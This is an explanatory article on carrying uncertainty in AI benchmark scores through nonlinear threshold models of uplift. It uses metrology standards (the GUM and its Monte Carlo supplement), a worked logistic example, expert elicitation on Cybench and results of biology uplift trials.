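# Carrying AI evaluation uncertainty through nonlinear threshold models

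## What it means to carry uncertainty from a score to an uplift estimate

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A common kind is the benchmark, in which the system attempts a fixed set of tasks and its score is the share it solves. When the tasks concern something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen, people use the score to judge how much harm someone could do with the system, and so whether to release it, restrict it or add safeguards. That judgement depends on uplift, which is how much more a person or group can achieve with the system than without it.

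A score-to-uplift model is a function that turns an evaluation score into an estimate of uplift. An analyst may write it down as a formula, or may use one implicitly by going straight from "the system solved 45% of the tasks" to "the risk is low".

The score is also uncertain, because the hundred tasks are a sample and a different hundred of the same kind would probably have given a different count. Anyone who relies on the uplift estimate therefore needs to know how the function translates uncertainty in the score into uncertainty in the estimate. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this the propagation of uncertainty and have had standard methods for it for decades.

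Carrying uncertainty from a score to an uplift estimate is easy when the function relating them is close to a straight line, because an error in the score then produces a proportional error in the uplift. But the function may not be close to a straight line. If a project has many steps and failure at any one of them ruins it, help that gets a novice through most of the steps may barely raise their chance of success, while slightly better help may raise it a great deal. Uplift would then stay near zero over a long range of scores, climb steeply over a short one and level off. A function like this is called a threshold model, because its output changes little except within a narrow band of scores. We need evidence to know how often real mappings have this shape. If they do, the uncertainty in the uplift estimate depends heavily on where the score sits relative to the band.

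### The GUM, Supplement 1 and the committee behind them

The standard methods come from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). Seven international organisations prepared it in 1993, and in 1997 they created the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The committee maintains and promotes the GUM and a companion vocabulary of measurement terms, according to *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Figures that ISO, the standards body, supplied for JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) show that 747 standards refer to the GUM.

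The best-known part of the GUM is the law of propagation, a linear rule that multiplies each input's uncertainty by the slope of the model at the best estimate and combines the results. In 2008 the JCGM added Supplement 1 (JCGM 101), which uses random (Monte Carlo) sampling to send whole probability distributions through the model. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, a JCGM member, reprints the full text as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). According to its introduction, the Monte Carlo method is useful in two situations. A threshold model can produce both at once. In the first, a straight line approximates the model badly, so the linear rule's estimate and standard uncertainty are unreliable. In the second, the output's distribution is far from the bell shape the older method assumes, for instance because it is very lopsided, so the intervals are unrealistic.

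"The GUM" ordinarily means the original guide, whose current version dates from 2008 and differs from the 1995 text only in minor corrections. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) explains that the committee extended the title "GUM" in 2017 to its whole suite of documents on uncertainty. Supplement 1 is due to become Part 7 of that suite, and the committee's minutes of January 2026 describe the draft as well advanced.

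The committee has also addressed nonlinear models in an amendment to the original guide, approved on 27 July 2026. The amendment is catalogued as ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026), with the subtitle "Nonlinearity in measurement models". Walter Bich, who convenes the working group on the GUM, made the case for it in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)* (2025). He pointed out that the guide corrected the estimate for curvature in some of its examples but never mentioned the correction in its main text.

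A benchmark score is partly the kind of quantity these documents cover. JCGM takes a broad view of measurement that includes essentially computational processes and properties of virtual objects, and it lists risk assessment among the uses of measurement uncertainty. The working group also held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and JCGM's minutes list the relevance of uncertainty to AI classification tasks among the takeaways. Supplement 1, however, is mainly concerned with "a well-defined physical quantity" that has an essentially unique value. The share of a certain kind of task that a system would solve comes fairly close to that description. Uplift fits it less well, because it depends on who the user is, what they attempt and what help they would have had otherwise. The mathematics still applies, because it needs only a function and distributions for the function's inputs, but using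 it here does not justify the confidence that metrologists have earned in measuring lengths and voltages.

### Quantities, distributions and intervals

To illustrate the terms, the rest of this discussion uses an example with an invented system, benchmark and threat. In the first half of the example, an AI model solves 45 of 100 tasks. S is the share of such tasks that the model would solve in the long run, and the best estimate of S is 0.45.

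S is an input quantity, something that goes into the score-to-uplift model. The uplift estimate that comes out is the output quantity. In the notation of OIML's edition of Supplement 1, the general relation is

Y = f(X₁, …, X_N),

where Y is a single output quantity, the X's are the N input quantities and f is the model. The example starts with only one input, so N = 1 and X₁ is S.

A probability distribution gives the probability that a quantity takes any given value or falls in any given set of values. One can write it as a distribution function, G(ξ) = Pr(X ≤ ξ), which rises from 0 to 1 as ξ increases, or as the slope of that function, the probability density. In the GUM tradition, a distribution describes knowledge about a quantity. S has one fixed value, and its distribution expresses how strongly the available information supports each candidate value. That information may include expert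 judgement as well as counts of successes and failures. Some inputs to an uplift model have no repeated observations, but a distribution is still the right way to express what people know about them.

The standard uncertainty of a quantity, written u, is the standard deviation of its distribution. For 45 successes in 100 independent tasks, the usual formula for a proportion gives √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.0497, so the example uses u(S) = 0.05. It also uses a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, for S.

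A coverage interval contains the value of a quantity with a stated probability, given the information available. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% coverage interval for S runs from 0.35 to 0.55. The JCGM asks people not to call this a confidence interval, because that term concerns how often a procedure would produce an interval containing the true value over many repetitions.

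Any quantity has more than one 95% interval. The probabilistically symmetric interval leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side, and the shortest interval is the narrowest that still holds 95%. The two are the same for a bell curve but differ for a lopsided distribution. In an illustration in OIML's edition, the symmetric interval is 1.76 units long and the shortest is 1.69. The gap is modest because the distribution is only mildly lopsided.

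### The three stages of the work

Supplement 1 divides an uncertainty evaluation into formulation, propagation and summarizing.

In the formulation stage, the analyst defines the output quantity, determines which input quantities it depends on, develops a model that relates them, and assigns a probability distribution to each input (or a joint distribution to inputs that are not independent). In the invented example, the output quantity is the share of the largest possible uplift that users realise, a number between 0 and 1. The input is S, with its normal distribution. The model is a threshold curve with two constants, assumed exact at first. In practice, nobody would know them exactly, so they would become input quantities with their own distributions.

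In the propagation stage, the analyst works out the distribution of the output from the model and the distributions of its inputs. These determine exactly one output distribution. In general, the linear rule and the Monte Carlo method only approximate it.

Summarizing means condensing that distribution into a few numbers. The JCGM lists the expectation (the mean of the distribution) as the estimate of the output, the standard deviation as its standard uncertainty, and a coverage interval with a stated probability. OIML's edition cautions that the expectation may not suit every application, and that some distributions have neither an expectation nor a standard deviation, although a coverage interval can always be obtained. Someone who has to decide about harm may also want the exceedance probability, which is not on the list. It is the probability that a quantity lies above a stated limit,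 and it comes from the same output distribution with no extra work.

Only the first stage, formulation, requires judgement. The other two are calculation, which a computer can carry out to any desired precision; according to the JCGM, they "require no further metrological information". More computing therefore can't repair a poor formulation. If the threshold is in the wrong place, a million random draws will give a precise but wrong answer. The JCGM describes the evaluation of uncertainty as "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one". This applies even more to uplift than to most laboratory work, because a laboratory can often check its model against known standards.

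### A curve with a narrow step

The second half of the example is the model itself. The share of the largest possible uplift that users realise is

f(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − T)/w)), with T = 0.60 and w = 0.02.

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The threshold position T is the score at the middle of the steep part, where users realise exactly half of the possible uplift. The threshold width w sets the scale over which the curve rises, but the climb from one tenth to nine tenths of the maximum spans about 4.4 times w, which here means scores from 0.556 to 0.644. On a plot, the curve looks flat outside that band, close to 0 below it and close to 1 above it.

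At the best estimate, (0.45 − 0.60)/0.02 = −7.5, so f(0.45) = 1/(1 + e^7.5) = 0.00055. An analyst who put only the best estimate through the model would conclude that users get about 1/1,800 of the possible uplift, and would probably stop worrying.

Now move the score by its own standard uncertainty, a step at a time.

| Score S | Distance from 0.45, in units of u(S) | f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1 | 0.000045 |
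| 0.45 | 0 | 0.00055 |
| 0.50 | +1 | 0.0067 |
| 0.55 | +2 | 0.076 |
| 0.60 | +3 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | +4 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | +5 | 0.993 |

Well below the threshold, where the curve looks flat, the formula is nearly the same as exp((S − T)/w), so the output grows exponentially and each extra 0.05 of score multiplies it by about 12. Raising the score by one standard uncertainty adds 0.0061 to the output, while lowering it by the same amount removes only 0.0005. A symmetric uncertainty in the score therefore becomes a very lopsided uncertainty in the uplift, which no single "plus or minus" figure describes well.

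The estimate itself is also in question. Because the curve always rises, 0.00055 is the median output, but the estimate reported in the GUM tradition is the expectation. Bich notes that with a nonlinear model the expectation can be far from the most probable value, with the median between them. Here the high scores raise the expectation. Under a normal distribution centred on 0.45, S has only about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 0.60, but at 0.60 the output is about 900 times its value at the best estimate.

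The 0.05 uncertainty in the score could become an uncertainty near 0.0005 in the uplift estimate, or near 0.006, or a much larger number that depends mostly on scores the model probably does not have.

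## Writing down the score-to-uplift model

The example assumes a logistic curve with its midpoint at a score of 0.60. With a real benchmark, the analyst has to choose a curve, and that choice can matter more than all the uncertainty in the score. If uplift instead rose in a straight line from zero at a score of 0 to its maximum at a score of 1, users of the system that solves 45 of 100 tasks would get 45% of the maximum uplift, compared with 0.055% on the logistic curve.

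The analyst also has to decide whose uplift the curve describes, and in what unit. A novice working alone and a criminal group with its own programmers need different help. If a system raises someone's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the uplift can be expressed as 5 percentage points or as a factor of 2. Published studies use both, so the analyst needs to convert their figures to the same unit before putting them on one curve.

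### Four candidate shapes

The simplest candidate is a straight line,

f(S) = a + bS,

on which each extra point of score adds the same amount, b. This is the right shape if the benchmark tasks resemble separate pieces of work and each piece is worth something by itself. Time saved is a plausible case, since a system that can do twice as many of a specialist's routine jobs saves roughly twice as many hours. A line is also a fair stand-in for any smooth curve over a range of scores so short that the curve hardly bends, and the law of propagation relies on exactly that.

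At the other extreme is a hard step,

f(S) = 0 for S < T, and f(S) = 1 for S ≥ T.

A single bottleneck skill could produce a threshold. If a project always fails without the skill, users can't learn it elsewhere, and a system either has it or lacks it, then uplift is zero until the score at which systems acquire the skill, where it jumps to its full value.

Decision rules also create steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's uplift as "material" only if plans written with its help beat unaided plans by a statistically significant margin and by at least 10% of the range of the grading scale. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An improvement of 9% of the range is therefore not material. If the output quantity is a verdict of this kind, the score-to-uplift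 model has a hard step even if users' abilities improve smoothly.

The example's logistic curve lies between the two and approaches the hard step as its width w shrinks towards zero. A bottleneck skill that systems acquire gradually, managing easy cases before hard ones, would justify this curve. So would a population of actors who each have a hard step at a different threshold. In that case, f(S) is the share of actors whose threshold is at or below S. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution with centre T and scale w, that share is exactly the logistic curve.

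Under this second reading, the width describes how much actors differ in the score they need, which people can debate. The standard deviation of a logistic distribution is πw/√3, which is 0.036 for w = 0.02. The example's curve therefore assumes that actors differ very little, since nearly all of them need a score between about 0.53 and 0.67. Someone who thinks real actors differ more should use a larger w.

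The fourth shape adds a floor and a ceiling:

P(S) = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) / (1 + exp(−(S − T)/w)).

Here P is the probability that an actor succeeds. The floor P₀ is that probability with no AI, and the ceiling P₁ is the probability with the best help a system could give. The ceiling may be far below 1, because advice does not supply materials, manual skill or luck in avoiding the police. Uplift is P(S) − P₀, and its largest possible value is P₁ − P₀. Dividing uplift by this maximum gives the plain logistic curve, so the example's f is the uplift from this fourth curve as a fraction of its maximum. To turn f(0.45) = 0.00055 into a probability, the analyst needs both P₀ and P₁. If P₀ were 5% and P₁ were 45%, the uplift would be 0.022 percentage points.

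Uplift may also have a floor. Even a weak system might help its users a little, for example by finding the right textbook chapter sooner, and give them 1% of the largest possible uplift whatever its score. The table compares the shapes at three scores, with T = 0.60 and w = 0.02 where they apply. The last row replaces the logistic curve with a normal cumulative distribution function with the same centre and standard deviation.

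| Shape | f(0.45) | f(0.55) | f(0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, f(S) = S | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Hard step at 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.00055 | 0.076 | 0.92 |
| Logistic with a 1% floor | 0.0105 | 0.085 | 0.92 |
| Normal distribution function | 0.00002 | 0.084 | 0.92 |

The last three rows are nearly the same at 0.55 and 0.65. The logistic and normal curves never differ by more than about 0.023, so telling them apart would take a very large amount of data. At 0.45, though, the logistic value is about 30 times the normal one, and the 1% floor raises the logistic value 19-fold. Far below the threshold, the answer therefore depends mostly on features of the curve that are not realistically measurable.

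### Chains in which every step must succeed

A chain of steps produces a somewhat different curve. If a project needs all n of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the project succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 18 steps, raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the project's chance of success from 2% to 15%, and raising p to 0.99 increases it to 83%. The curve starts flat and gets steeper all the way to p = 1, without leveling off at the top.

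The number 18 comes from a trial described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which the developer, Anthropic, reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The grading rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

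If the 18 points were independent and equally hard, which they surely are not, an average of 6.6 failures would mean that a participant gets each point right with probability 0.63 and all 18 right with probability 0.63 to the 18th power, or about 0.03%. An average of 4.3 failures would raise these probabilities to 0.76 and 0.7%. Reducing errors by about a third therefore makes a flawless protocol some 27 times as likely, though still unlikely. Differences in skill between participants would push both chances of a flawless protocol up. Nobody actually wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt with either model had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that it would consider a mean below 1.8 failures notable. By the same rough arithmetic, a mean of 1.8 gives a 15% chance of a flawless protocol.

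A chain therefore gives a good reason to expect a threshold and a way to guess where it lies. The chance of getting through 18 steps passes one half at p = 0.96. The arithmetic doesn't show how a benchmark score relates to p. It also covers only the written protocol, and Anthropic stresses that a large gap between protocol and laboratory would remain even if the protocol were perfect.

### What experts judged: Cybench and malware

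One way to draw the curve is to ask experts in the field. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this for cyberattacks in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Language models rarely solve a slow exercise without also solving the faster ones, so the hardest exercise a model can solve is a reasonable summary of its ability.

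The scenario is a cybercrime group that attacks a company in the S&P 500 with targeted phishing emails, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. The experts estimated the probability of only one step, that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware. They were to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the language model without restrictions. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the probability without a language model at 25%, and the experts received that figure as their starting point.

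Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government. Eleven accepted, two of those could not attend, and two more left after the first hour. The researchers later dropped the answers of two participants who had misunderstood the question. That left seven people's estimates for the first two exercises and five for the other three.

The workshop took two hours online and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts worked through five exercises, from easiest to hardest. For each one, they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down a first estimate, assuming that this was the hardest exercise the model could solve. They then saw the others' estimates, discussed them for five minutes, and had two and a half minutes to revise their own. The discussion is meant to clear up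 misunderstandings and share evidence rather than to reach consensus, and the organisers average the final estimates.

The experts worked in two separate groups, A and B. The averages below follow from the individual final estimates that Murray and colleagues publish.

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise solved | Experts | Mean | Mean of group A | Mean of group B | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
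| 7 minutes | 7 | 28% | 28% | 27% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 36% | 42% | 28% | 27–45% |
| 123 minutes | 5 | 35% | 39% | 30% | 30–45% |
| 244 minutes | 5 | 48% | 58% | 33% | 33–60% |
| 330 minutes | 5 | 58% | 72% | 38% | 38–75% |

Murray and colleagues summarise this as a probability of 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that solves the whole benchmark.

Group A's estimates stay fairly low and then climb sharply over the last two exercises, like the lower half of a threshold curve. Its members reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill and would gain a great deal from a model that solves hard problems. Group B's estimates rise slowly and almost linearly. Its members thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware work is messy and requires solving many connected problems at once. For the hardest exercise, group A put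 the uplift at 47 percentage points and group B at 13, a 3.6-fold difference for the same model.

The five columns of answers are closer to two opinions than to five independent measurements, because each group settled on its own line of argument during the discussion. One member of group B moved from 75% to 30% on the first exercise after hearing the others. Some participants also reported feeling a pull to raise their estimate each time because the exercises kept getting harder. The answers never level off, so they contain no information about a ceiling.

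For someone writing down a model, the workshop is most useful as a record of what informed people disagree about. A more precise score would not settle that disagreement, because both groups were looking at the same hypothetical score. Murray and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say that building more exercises of this kind won't help. They prefer evaluations that more closely resemble the real activity, with uplift studies as their leading example.

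### What trials measured

An uplift trial gives some people an AI system, gives others only the internet, and compares how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned them to work with or without language models. Those with access could use the leading systems of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

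The main result was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks, which was 4 of 77 (5.2%) with language models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) with the internet only. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction and a more than twofold improvement. The trial had much less power than intended because its designers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

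Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with language models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best available estimate for hands-on work, but the researchers chose the statistical model after seeing the results, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The language models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against using the result as a worst case for frontier systems.

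The step-level results are more informative about shape. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group completed each step except one, the final completion of the molecular cloning task, in which participants assemble pieces of DNA. Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for that task. Participants who used them ordered materials sooner, but ordered the right ones about as often as the others did. A bottleneck in the chain of steps would produce this pattern of more progress at almost every step but no more people finishing. A small effect combined with bad luck would too, and nine successes in total are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

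Uplift was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The models were largely from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so systems with roughly the same benchmark scores gave an uplift of more than 3 times on one output quantity and perhaps 1.4 times on another. Models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the uplift also depended on how well people used the help.

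Developers run their own trials, which are usually small and usually test written plans. In Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons acquisition trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, and Deloitte graded the drafts. In their comparison of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues list the aided scores as 2.53 times the unaided score with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) records no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

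Anthropic's 2026 virology trial comes closest to tracing a curve, because separate groups wrote the same kind of protocol with three successive models. The mean number of critical failures was 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. It is odd that participants had more failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but the groups had only 10 to 12 members, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work, while the others had three. In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

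The largest of the newer trials, by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants with a little relevant coursework. They planned attacks in invented scenarios in all four CBRN domains, using an unreleased model, a search engine, or one and then the other. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. In every domain they rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level, from 19% of plans in biology to 69% in chemistry. Material uplift appeared only in the radiological domain. Amazon then added safeguards, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift there. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are again expert judgement, although about real documents.

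Each of these trials gives at most one or two points on a curve, at the scores of the models that existed. Such a point constrains the rest of the curve only loosely. Suppose the floor P₀ is the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate, the ceiling P₁ is an invented 50%, and 77 novices use the example's system, which scores 0.45. On average, about 5.1 of them should succeed if the threshold is 0.60, and about 7.6 if it is 0.50. Chance moves a count of this size by 2 or 3 in either direction, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two thresholds. Yet f(0.45) is 0.00055 with the threshold at 0.60 and 0.076 with it at 0.50, which is 137 times as large.

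A finding of no significant uplift is consistent with a curve that stays flat over a long range of scores and with one that turns upward at the next model. The steep part may lie at scores that no tested system has reached, where the analyst's choice of formula alone determines the curve.

### When the benchmark runs out

Ability may have no upper limit, but benchmark scores do. Once a system solves nearly all of a benchmark, a better system can score only slightly higher, and people call the benchmark saturated. If the score follows a logistic curve as ability grows, a rise from 95% to 99% takes about as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 84%.

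When a test saturates, the curve of score against ability flattens, which makes the curve of uplift against score steep. The slope of uplift against score equals the slope of uplift against ability divided by the slope of score against ability, so it becomes very large as the divisor approaches zero. All the uplift from further progress then falls within a narrow range of scores just below 100%. A model builder who sees no scores above that range may draw a plateau there, but the plateau would be an artefact of the test.

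Figures in Anthropic's system card show how this could look. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, scores on two automated virology tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, and the mean number of critical failures in the protocol trial fell from 6.6 to 4.3. The trial groups were small, so the drop in failures is uncertain. Taken at face value, though, a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 on the automated tasks went with the large change in the chain calculation above.

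According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most of the publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk have saturated rapidly, with systems going from mostly below human experts in early 2023 to clearly above them. Anthropic left several saturated tests out of its 2026 card. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beats the best human results on every task in its suite for automated AI research, so the suite no longer provides evidence that a model is below the dangerous level.

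A benchmark score can also move quickly from one flat end of the uplift curve to the other. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is on a corrected set of problems, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, if a risk analyst had tied an uplift curve to such a benchmark, the score would have been very informative for only about fourteen months.

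One remedy is to use tests without a maximum score, such as how many times faster a model makes a piece of code. Anthropic still reports results from that suite for tasks of this kind. Another is to use the difficulty of the hardest task solved, as with Cybench. Murray and colleagues add that difficulty should rise smoothly through the benchmark, so that a small gain in score can't correspond to a disproportionately large gain in practice. This requirement bears directly on threshold models. A measure based on a list of tasks still has a maximum, and the hardest exercise they used took people five and a half hours.

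### Whether one score can predict uplift at all

Some people object to modelling uplift from a score at all, because uplift depends on the user, the domain and the kind of work, and no single number about a model contains that information. The trials support this objection. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one unreleased model gave material uplift in one of four domains, and they conclude that general benchmarks alone can't predict differences between domains and that each domain needs its own evaluation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes how uplift also varies between users. Lone actors mainly gain information and advice and still lack practical skill, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on what they learn. States may gain little relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.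 The review recommends separate uplift figures for different groups and warns against extrapolating from one benchmark or one set of users.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as imperfect measures of capability and responds by having each mapping cover less. It splits a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability of success at each step and the damage, and it does this separately for different kinds of attacker and target. A benchmark then informs only the factors it is relevant to, and uplift studies, red-team exercises or incident reports can inform the rest.

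They also argue that vagueness has its own drawbacks. If an assessor predicts that damage will rise "significantly", hardly anything could prove them wrong, whereas a prediction of a tenfold rise could be proved wrong within a year. Explicit numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree, as they did with groups A and B.

This reply seems right about the value of writing the model down, but it gives much less support to any particular curve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI, which makes such models hard to check against outcomes.

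In the notation of Supplement 1, the objection is that a function of S alone has too few inputs. The analyst must either include the actor's skill, the type of task and the time available in the list X₁, …, X_N with the score, or fix them and state their values. The example fixes them, so its curve applies to one invented threat and one kind of user. Its values for T and w are guesses, even though they are given to two decimal places.

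## Assigning distributions to the score and the other inputs

The invented example has one uncertain input so far, the score S. An estimate of harm needs several more: the floor P₀ and ceiling P₁ of the actor's chance of success, the number of attempts people make in a year, and the loss when an attempt succeeds. (Doubt about the threshold position and width is doubt about the model itself.)

Supplement 1 describes two main ways to assign a distribution to an input based on what is known about it. The analyst can start from a prior distribution and update it with data using Bayes' theorem, or use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the distribution that adds as little as possible to the known facts. OIML's edition allows other approaches but asks analysts to record their reasons, and it makes whoever formulates the model responsible for the quality of the result.

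The Supplement also has a table of ready-made assignments. These are the rows that an uplift estimate is most likely to need.

| What the analyst knows | Distribution | Standard uncertainty | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits a and b | Rectangular | (b − a)/√12 | The ceiling P₁ |
| Limits that may each be off by d | Curvilinear trapezoid | √((b − a)²/12 + d²/9) | The same, with vaguer limits |
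| An estimate and its standard uncertainty u | Normal | u | A score on a large benchmark |
| Only an estimate x of a quantity that can't be negative | Exponential | x | A shortfall in a score |
| n independent readings with standard deviation s | Scaled and shifted t | √((n − 1)/(n − 3)) × s/√n | Repeated runs of a test |
| A count of q events | Gamma | √(q + 1) | Attacks in a year |
| Several estimates with their uncertainties and correlations | Multivariate normal | One for each quantity | Two scores from one test set-up |

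### Limits, estimates and counts

Suppose the analyst knows only that the ceiling P₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A rectangular distribution makes every value in that range equally probable, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard uncertainty of 0.173. If each limit could be off by 0.1, a curvilinear trapezoidal distribution raises the standard uncertainty only to 0.176, but it also allows values as low as 0.1 and as high as 0.9.

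The rectangular distribution depends on the scale the analyst uses. Suppose the floor P₀ is known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.1. A rectangular distribution for P₀ has a mean of about 0.05 and puts 91% of the probability above 0.01. A rectangular distribution for the logarithm of P₀ gives P₀ a mean of about 0.02 and puts half the probability above 0.01. The logarithmic version seems more sensible for a probability that could be anywhere within two orders of magnitude.

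The normal distribution is the maximum-entropy choice when the analyst knows only an estimate and its standard uncertainty. For a probability, the analyst also knows that the value lies between 0 and 1. If the estimate of P₀ is 5% with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points, a normal distribution gives a 4.8% chance that P₀ is negative. A distribution confined to the range from 0 to 1 avoids this.

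For counts of events, the Supplement assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate and starts from a flat prior for that rate. Four recorded attacks in a year give a gamma distribution with mean 5 and standard uncertainty 2.2. A year without any recorded attacks gives a mean of 1 and a 5% chance that the underlying rate is above three a year. The stated uncertainty is too small if one group carried out several of the attacks, and the estimated rates are too low if victims did not disclose some of them.

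### Solved tasks out of a fixed number

The score in the example is also a count, but it can't exceed 100, so the gamma distribution is wrong for it. The Supplement's table has no row for successes out of a fixed number of trials. By Bayes' theorem, if every value of S from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, 45 successes in 100 independent tasks give S a beta distribution with parameters 46 and 56, whose density is proportional to S⁴⁵(1 − S)⁵⁵.

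In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend this beta distribution for small benchmarks. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation. They simulated evaluations of systems whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the beta distribution and the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, both did well even with very few questions.

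In the running example, though, the beta distribution barely differs from the normal one. Its mean is 0.451 instead of 0.450, and its standard deviation is 0.049 instead of 0.050. The relative difference is larger in the upper tail. The chance that S exceeds 0.60 is 1 in 740 under the normal distribution and 1 in 820 under the beta. The chance that S exceeds 0.65 is 1 in 32,000 under the normal and 1 in 47,000 under the beta. Even so, switching from the normal to the beta changes the expected output of the example's curve by less than 2%.

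The choice of distribution matters much more when there are few tasks and the score is near 0 or 1. If a system solves 2 of 20 tasks, the binomial formula gives a standard uncertainty of 0.067, and the normal distribution gives S a 0.14% chance of exceeding 0.30. The beta distribution gives 2.7%, which is 19 times as much. If the system solves none of the 20, the binomial formula gives an uncertainty of zero, which implies that the system will certainly never solve such a task. The beta distribution leaves an 11% chance that it would solve more than a tenth of such tasks. Tests of dangerous abilities often use a small set of expensive tasks and produce low scores.

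With no successes in 20 tasks, the Bayesian answer depends on the prior, as critics of these methods object, so an analyst should try more than one prior. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated systems that were mostly good or mostly bad but kept the flat prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

### Tasks that succeed or fail together

All of this assumed that the 100 tasks were independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several attacks on one piece of software. A system that fails one task in a group is more likely to fail the others, so 100 such tasks provide less information than 100 independent ones.

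If the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the standard rule multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so u(S) rises from 0.050 to 0.086. The threshold at 0.60 is then 1.7 standard uncertainties above the estimate instead of 3, and the chance that S exceeds it rises from 0.13% to 4.1%. Allowing for groups therefore multiplies that chance by about 30, whereas replacing the normal distribution with the beta changed it by only a tenth.

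The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but large corrections occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, cites a 2024 analysis by Miller in which clustered standard errors could be more than three times the naive ones. Tripling u(S) in the example would give S a 16% chance of exceeding the threshold.

The correction is unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither plain nor clustered standard errors gave intervals with the right coverage on small benchmarks, but a hierarchical model did. This model draws each group's success rate from a beta distribution around the system's overall rate, and uses the data to estimate both the overall rate and how much the groups differ.

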